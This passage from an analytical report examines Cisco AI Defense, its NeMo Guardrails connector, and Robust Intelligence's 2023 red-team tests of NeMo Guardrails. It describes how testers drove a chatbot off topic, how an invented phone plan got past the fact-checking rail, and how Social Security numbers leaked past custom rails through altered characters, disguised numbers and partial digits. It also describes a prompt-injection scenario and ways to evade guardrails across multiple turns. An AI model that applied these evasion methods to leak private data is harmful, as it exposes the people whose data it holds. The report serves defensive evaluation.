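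Cisco illustrates the combination with a fictional scenario in which an agent responds to a newly discovered security flaw. The agent identifies the affected devices and files repair tickets through an approved MCP server. AI Defense detects a prompt injection in that exchange designed to steal data about the devices and blocks the call. The server had already passed the scan, so only the run-time inspection prevents the theft. The six Atlanta test cases did not test this behavior, since none involved an agent or a tool call.

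It is unclear whether Cisco has released the OpenShell integration. Cisco wrote in March 2026 that AI Defense "will" support OpenShell, but VentureBeat listed the added guardrails as already shipped. Cisco's later post about cloud deployment described the integration in the present tense but gave no release date.

### Attack tests with Claude Mythos

On November 9, 2026, Cisco announced that it would add Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to its adaptive attack tests. According to Chang and Varakantam, Mythos will help the testing software analyze a target, generate ideas for attacks and turn them into specific prompts.

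Mythos is good at devising attacks and could also help criminals, so Cisco plans to limit what customers can do with it. Customers will choose a target and an objective but will have no direct access to the model. AI Defense will test only systems that the customer has permission to attack, link each test to a named person and keep records for review.

Cisco announced the feature before it was available. Narcisi (2026) reported in *Cisco Puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that it was "coming soon for select enterprises" and that Cisco might still change the dates, scope and regions. DJ Sampath, the Cisco executive responsible for AI software, nevertheless described it to Narcisi as if it were already available: "we give access to Mythos via Cisco AI Defense". Cisco already offered the standard and adaptive tests that Mythos is meant to improve. For hybrid customers,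 though, Mythos could not help with attacks over several messages unless Cisco also removed the limitation it reported in August.

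## Robust Intelligence's 2023 tests of NeMo Guardrails and the later integration

An application can also reach AI Defense through NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Cisco and NVIDIA connected the two products in late 2025. In 2023, Robust Intelligence, the startup whose technology became AI Defense, tested NeMo Guardrails and concluded that it was not ready to protect production applications.

### How NeMo Guardrails works

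NVIDIA calls the checks in its toolkit rails. At its simplest, a rail is any function that makes a yes-or-no decision about a piece of text, according to Red Hat, which supports NeMo Guardrails in its OpenShift AI product. A rail can be a limit on message length or a trained model that recognises attacks. Developers choose rails in a set of configuration files, and one server can hold several sets, such as one for each department of a company.

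Rails work at three main points in a conversation:

- Input rails check the user's message before the model receives it and can block it there.
- Dialogue rails control what the application does next. A developer can, for example, define a polite refusal for questions about other subjects.
- Output rails check the model's answer before the user receives it.

Developers can write the rails and the course of a conversation in Colang, which CrowdStrike describes as a language for modelling interactions.

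Some rails rely on a language model. A self-check rail sends a model the text, a list of unwanted content, and a question about whether the application should block the text. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library*, the quality of the check depends strongly on the model's capability.

### The jobs-report chatbot

NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023, and Robust Intelligence published its first results on May 31. *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) tested version 0.1.0 with one of NVIDIA's example configurations, a chatbot that answers questions about the US government's April 2023 jobs report and declines all others. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model.

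The rails generally worked on simple off-topic questions, but questions about health care often led the bot away from its subject, presumably because the jobs report mentions that sector several times. After the first slip, the testers could take the bot further off topic, until it answered questions about George W. Bush, the Franco-Prussian War and the *Back to the Future* films. Robust Intelligence called this "unfettered access" to the model but also reported that the bot still answered only factual questions.

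The bot was also erratic in other ways. It applied an instruction from earlier in the session that the testers had not repeated, and it once asked and answered its own question. By the end of one chat, it refused to answer a relevant question about the jobs report. Its behaviour could also change sharply after a restart. The testers could not tell whether the variation came from the rails, the model or both, but they thought the problem was more fundamental than unfinished example rails.

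### Phone plans and private data

In a second post, Robust Intelligence looked at false answers and leaks. It invented a phone company with 50 plans and adapted NVIDIA's example rails so a bot would recommend only those plans. When the testers supplied the plans as a table, the bot made up plans of its own. They attributed this to language models' difficulty with tables and rewrote the plans as sentences. In the last version, they also used NVIDIA's fact-checking rail, which compares an answer with the supplied information.

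The bot then answered three questions almost without error. On the fourth, it offered plan 55, which did not exist, with 30 gigabytes of data a month for 69.99. No real plan included that much data or cost that much. The fact-checking rail let the answer through. After discussions with NVIDIA, Robust Intelligence traced the failure to the model's difficulty in checking many facts in a single request.

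For the leak tests, Robust Intelligence gave a bot a fake employee table with a column of numbers that stood in for US Social Security numbers. The toolkit had no rail for private data, so the testers wrote one and strengthened it twice:

| Version of the rail | What it looked for in the bot's answer | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| First | The name of the column | An answer with altered characters |
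| Second | Also nine digits in the usual format | A number in disguised form |
| Third | Also any information about the numbers, as judged by a language model | The last four digits of a number |

The number that got past the second version was partly wrong, and some of its digits belonged to another employee. Robust Intelligence expected that an attacker could correct such errors with more questions. It also expected better models to make the attack easier, because they would follow the attacker's instructions more accurately. It called further tuning of the rails a "futile cat-and-mouse game".

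### NVIDIA's reply and the press coverage

Robust Intelligence showed that these failures could happen, but it reported selected conversations and gave no failure rates. NVIDIA had already warned that its examples showed how to build rails and were not finished safety features. Robust Intelligence acknowledged the warning but still considered the examples a good representation of how well the system could perform. The testers were new to the product and admitted that their private-data rail might not be the best the toolkit allowed. Robust Intelligence also sold a competing product, AI Firewall, and ended both posts by offering a demonstration of it.

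Robust Intelligence wrote that NeMo Guardrails was "an impressive effort" moving in the right direction, but advised companies not to rely on it in production without more testing.

The press account was harsher. According to the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023), the researchers overcame the restrictions within hours and advised clients to avoid the product. The newspaper led with the leak of private data and described how a simple letter substitution had caused it. It did not mention that the testers had written the private-data rail themselves. The substitution also appears to match their test of the rail's first and weakest version, which looked only for the column's name. The Decoder's short notice, *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework*, reported the leak and the advice without that context.

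Jonathan Cohen, NVIDIA's vice-president of applied research, told the Financial Times that the toolkit was a "starting point" and that the tests had identified further steps a production application would need. He said NVIDIA had received no other reports of misbehaviour but declined to say how many businesses used the software.

After the newspaper asked for comment, NVIDIA told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one root cause. Robust Intelligence also wrote that NVIDIA had resolved one issue and planned to address the rest. Neither account identifies the issue, so it is unclear which failures the fix would have prevented.

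### Changes to the toolkit since 2023

When Cisco announced the integration in 2025, it described NeMo Guardrails as "a leading open-source framework" with a "robust architecture". By then the toolkit had changed substantially. NVIDIA now supplies dedicated models for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection. It also offers checks for private data, which the 2023 testers had to write themselves.

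NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show the toolkit expanding from chatbots to agents. Version 0.17.0 added support for tool calls and for workflows with several agents. Version 0.18.0 added a cache for guardrail models' verdicts and let developers apply rails to a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Version 0.21.0 added an optional engine that, according to NVIDIA, runs input and output rails in parallel to save time. Red Hat contributed a rail for trained text classifiers to version 0.23.

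In version 0.24.0, NVIDIA let each rail return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform a text. It also fixed cases in which a failed check could count as a pass. For example, the toolkit had treated a check as successful if it could not read a content-safety model's reply. This is a serious error in a security tool because the application appears to have protection that it lacks.

NVIDIA advertises that running five rails in parallel improves compliance with a company's policies and adds about half a second of delay. On its product page, it lists the improvement as 1.4 times in one place and 1.5 times in another. The 2023 results are weak evidence about the current version, which has different models, rails and engines.

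### The AI Defense connector

On October 1, 2025, a developer with the username rucpande (2025) submitted the code that connects the two products on GitHub. The username matches the name of Ruchika Pandey, the Cisco engineer who wrote the company's announcement. During review that month, one reviewer pointed out that the code had no timeout, so an unresponsive AI Defense service could hold up an application indefinitely. Another comment concerned what would happen if a verdict was missing. The developer added a timeout and made the connector block content by default when a check fails.

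Cisco's October 28 announcement came before NVIDIA released the connector in version 0.18.0, around November 6 or 7. Dependabot (2025), an automated service that proposes software updates, was already offering that version on November 7.

To use the connector, a developer enters the address of an AI Defense service and an access key, then turns on an input check and an output check. The address can lead to Cisco's cloud or to a private deployment, according to NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*. An exchange then proceeds as follows:

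1. NeMo Guardrails sends the user's message to AI Defense's Inspection API.
2. If the verdict is safe, the message continues to any remaining rails and the model.
3. NeMo Guardrails sends the model's answer to the same API.
4. If that verdict is also safe, the user receives the answer.

The connector handles blocking, which developers who call the Inspection API directly would have to program themselves. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.ai_defense.actions*, it can only allow or block a text, so it has no equivalent of AI Defense's rewrite mode.

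Two settings determine what happens when a check fails. The timeout is 30 seconds unless the developer changes it. The other setting chooses between failing closed, the default, and failing open:

| Event | Fail closed (default) | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Defense returns "safe" | Text continues | Text continues |
| AI Defense returns "unsafe" | Blocked | Blocked |
| Network error, or no reply within the timeout | Blocked | Text continues uninspected |
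| Reply lacks required information | Blocked | Text continues uninspected |
| Access key or service address is missing | Blocked | Blocked |

If AI Defense stops responding while a customer is using a chatbot, NeMo Guardrails by default waits up to 30 seconds and then blocks the message before it reaches the model, so an outage of AI Defense also stops the chatbot. If the developer has chosen to fail open, NeMo Guardrails sends the message to the model after the same wait. The model's answer then triggers a second call to AI Defense, so the customer could wait about a minute, plus the time the model needs, for an answer that AI Defense has not checked.

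Failing open keeps the application available, but an attacker who overloaded AI Defense would disable its inspection. A shorter timeout would reduce the wait under either setting. Cisco reports that AI Defense completes 99% of its checks within 250 milliseconds, so a limit of a few seconds should rarely interrupt a working service.

A company can keep NeMo Guardrails and replace AI Defense with a competitor's product, because the toolkit also works with other vendors' services. Version 0.24.0 added F5's guardrails to NVIDIA's catalogue, and CrowdStrike offers a connector for its Falcon AIDR product. *Zscaler AI Guard and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar connector for Zscaler's service. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* presents an arrangement in which the toolkit's own rails check each prompt first, and only prompts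 that pass go to the outside service.

### The integration against the criteria of 2023

Robust Intelligence ended its 2023 posts with three criteria for a satisfactory guardrail. The guardrail should respond correctly and consistently to the same prompt over time, users should not be able to get around it over many messages, and its performance should not fall when the wording changes. Cisco now sells the successor to Robust Intelligence's technology, so it is fair to judge the integration by the same criteria.

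#### Consistent and correct verdicts

The connector turns each check into a clear decision, and by default it doesn't let unsafe text through during an outage. If a developer chooses to fail open, a message that was blocked earlier can pass during an outage. Cisco also updates its detection models continuously, which may improve the verdicts but can also change the verdict for the same message over time. The toolkit's cache would return a stored verdict for an identical message, but NVIDIA describes it for guardrail models such as its own, not for AI Defense.

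Separately from the Atlanta results, Cisco reports that AI Defense caught 84.3% of attacks in a benchmark of 80,000 Dutch prompts by the company ML6, and that 84.7% of its alarms were correct. It had the best combined score of the products tested.

In Cisco's own test in nine languages, AI Defense wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.8% of harmless conversations. Cisco expects a much lower rate in normal use because attacks made up about 14% of the test. But the proportion of attacks does not affect the share of harmless conversations that are flagged. That share would fall only if everyday conversations were easier to classify than the harmless ones in the test.

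#### Manipulation over many turns

The connector is weakest on this criterion. Its documented inputs are one user prompt or one model response, with no field for conversation history. If an application supplies both, the connector inspects the response. According to Cisco's *Inspect conversations*, the Inspection API itself accepts a list of messages, so an application could send it a whole conversation. Cisco also claims that AI Defense can classify the direction of an exchange, not just its latest message.

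A request split across several harmless-looking messages could therefore pass the input check, although the toolkit's dialogue rails might keep the conversation on topic. Developers who want AI Defense to consider earlier messages would have to write their own connection to the API.

#### The same verdict for different wording

Red Hat demonstrated in September 2026 how much this depends on the type of rail. A rail that searched for a known attack phrase failed when the tester put an accent on one letter. A longer list of patterns stopped three obvious attacks but missed four subtler ones, and it blocked four harmless questions that contained similar words. A small trained classifier judged 12 of the 13 prompts correctly. The tester chose the prompts to illustrate the problem, so the score is not a general measure of accuracy.

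AI Defense also uses trained classifiers, which should make it less sensitive to wording than a list of phrases. Cisco found similar accuracy in all nine languages, with combined scores from 0.80 for Arabic to 0.86 for Portuguese, but it labelled the test data using its own definitions. Similar averages do not show that a message keeps its verdict after someone translates, misspells or encodes it. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that a single adversarial token deceived 15 guardrail models 44.5% of the time on average. Its abstract does not name the models, so the figure cannot be applied to AI Defense or NeMo Guardrails.

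### Remaining weaknesses and the missing joint test

The connector mainly addresses leaks, one of the three kinds of failure that Robust Intelligence found in 2023. The Inspection API's documentation lists eleven rules, which cover prompt injection, program code, several kinds of harmful content, and personal, health and payment data. None of them checks whether an answer is true or stays on a particular subject, so the connector would not be expected to stop the jobs-report bot from drifting off topic or the phone bot from inventing plan 55. NVIDIA's topic and fact-checking rails still handle those tasks, although a customer could build a custom AI Defense guardrail for a forbidden subject. Cisco likewise says that NeMo Guardrails controls the conversation, while AI Defense protects data and detects threats.

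Even for leaks, the connector does not remove what Robust Intelligence considered the fundamental problem, which is that the chatbot has access to private data. The company's main advice was to remove private data from the chatbot's knowledge base or disconnect the two. A model that can read a Social Security number can also encode it, split it up or release it one digit at a time, and an output check must recognise every version. The advice applied to all guardrails and firewalls, including the company's own. Cisco reports no Atlanta test with a disguised Social Security number. Companies that use RAG still need to control which documents the application can retrieve for each user.

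The Atlanta build provides no evidence of how AI Defense and NeMo Guardrails perform together. Cisco describes a RAG request as passing through AI Defense and then NeMo Guardrails, but its diagram marks some guardrail points as "Future". None of the six AI Defense test cases covers NeMo Guardrails. The connector also uses a different order, with NeMo Guardrails calling AI Defense, so testing the Atlanta arrangement would not have tested the connector.

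A joint test would also need to measure how much protection the second product adds. The AI Defense cluster in Atlanta already runs NVIDIA containers for content safety and jailbreak detection, and NVIDIA supplies models for the same two tasks with NeMo Guardrails. If both products use the same or similar models, an attack that gets past one may well get past the other.
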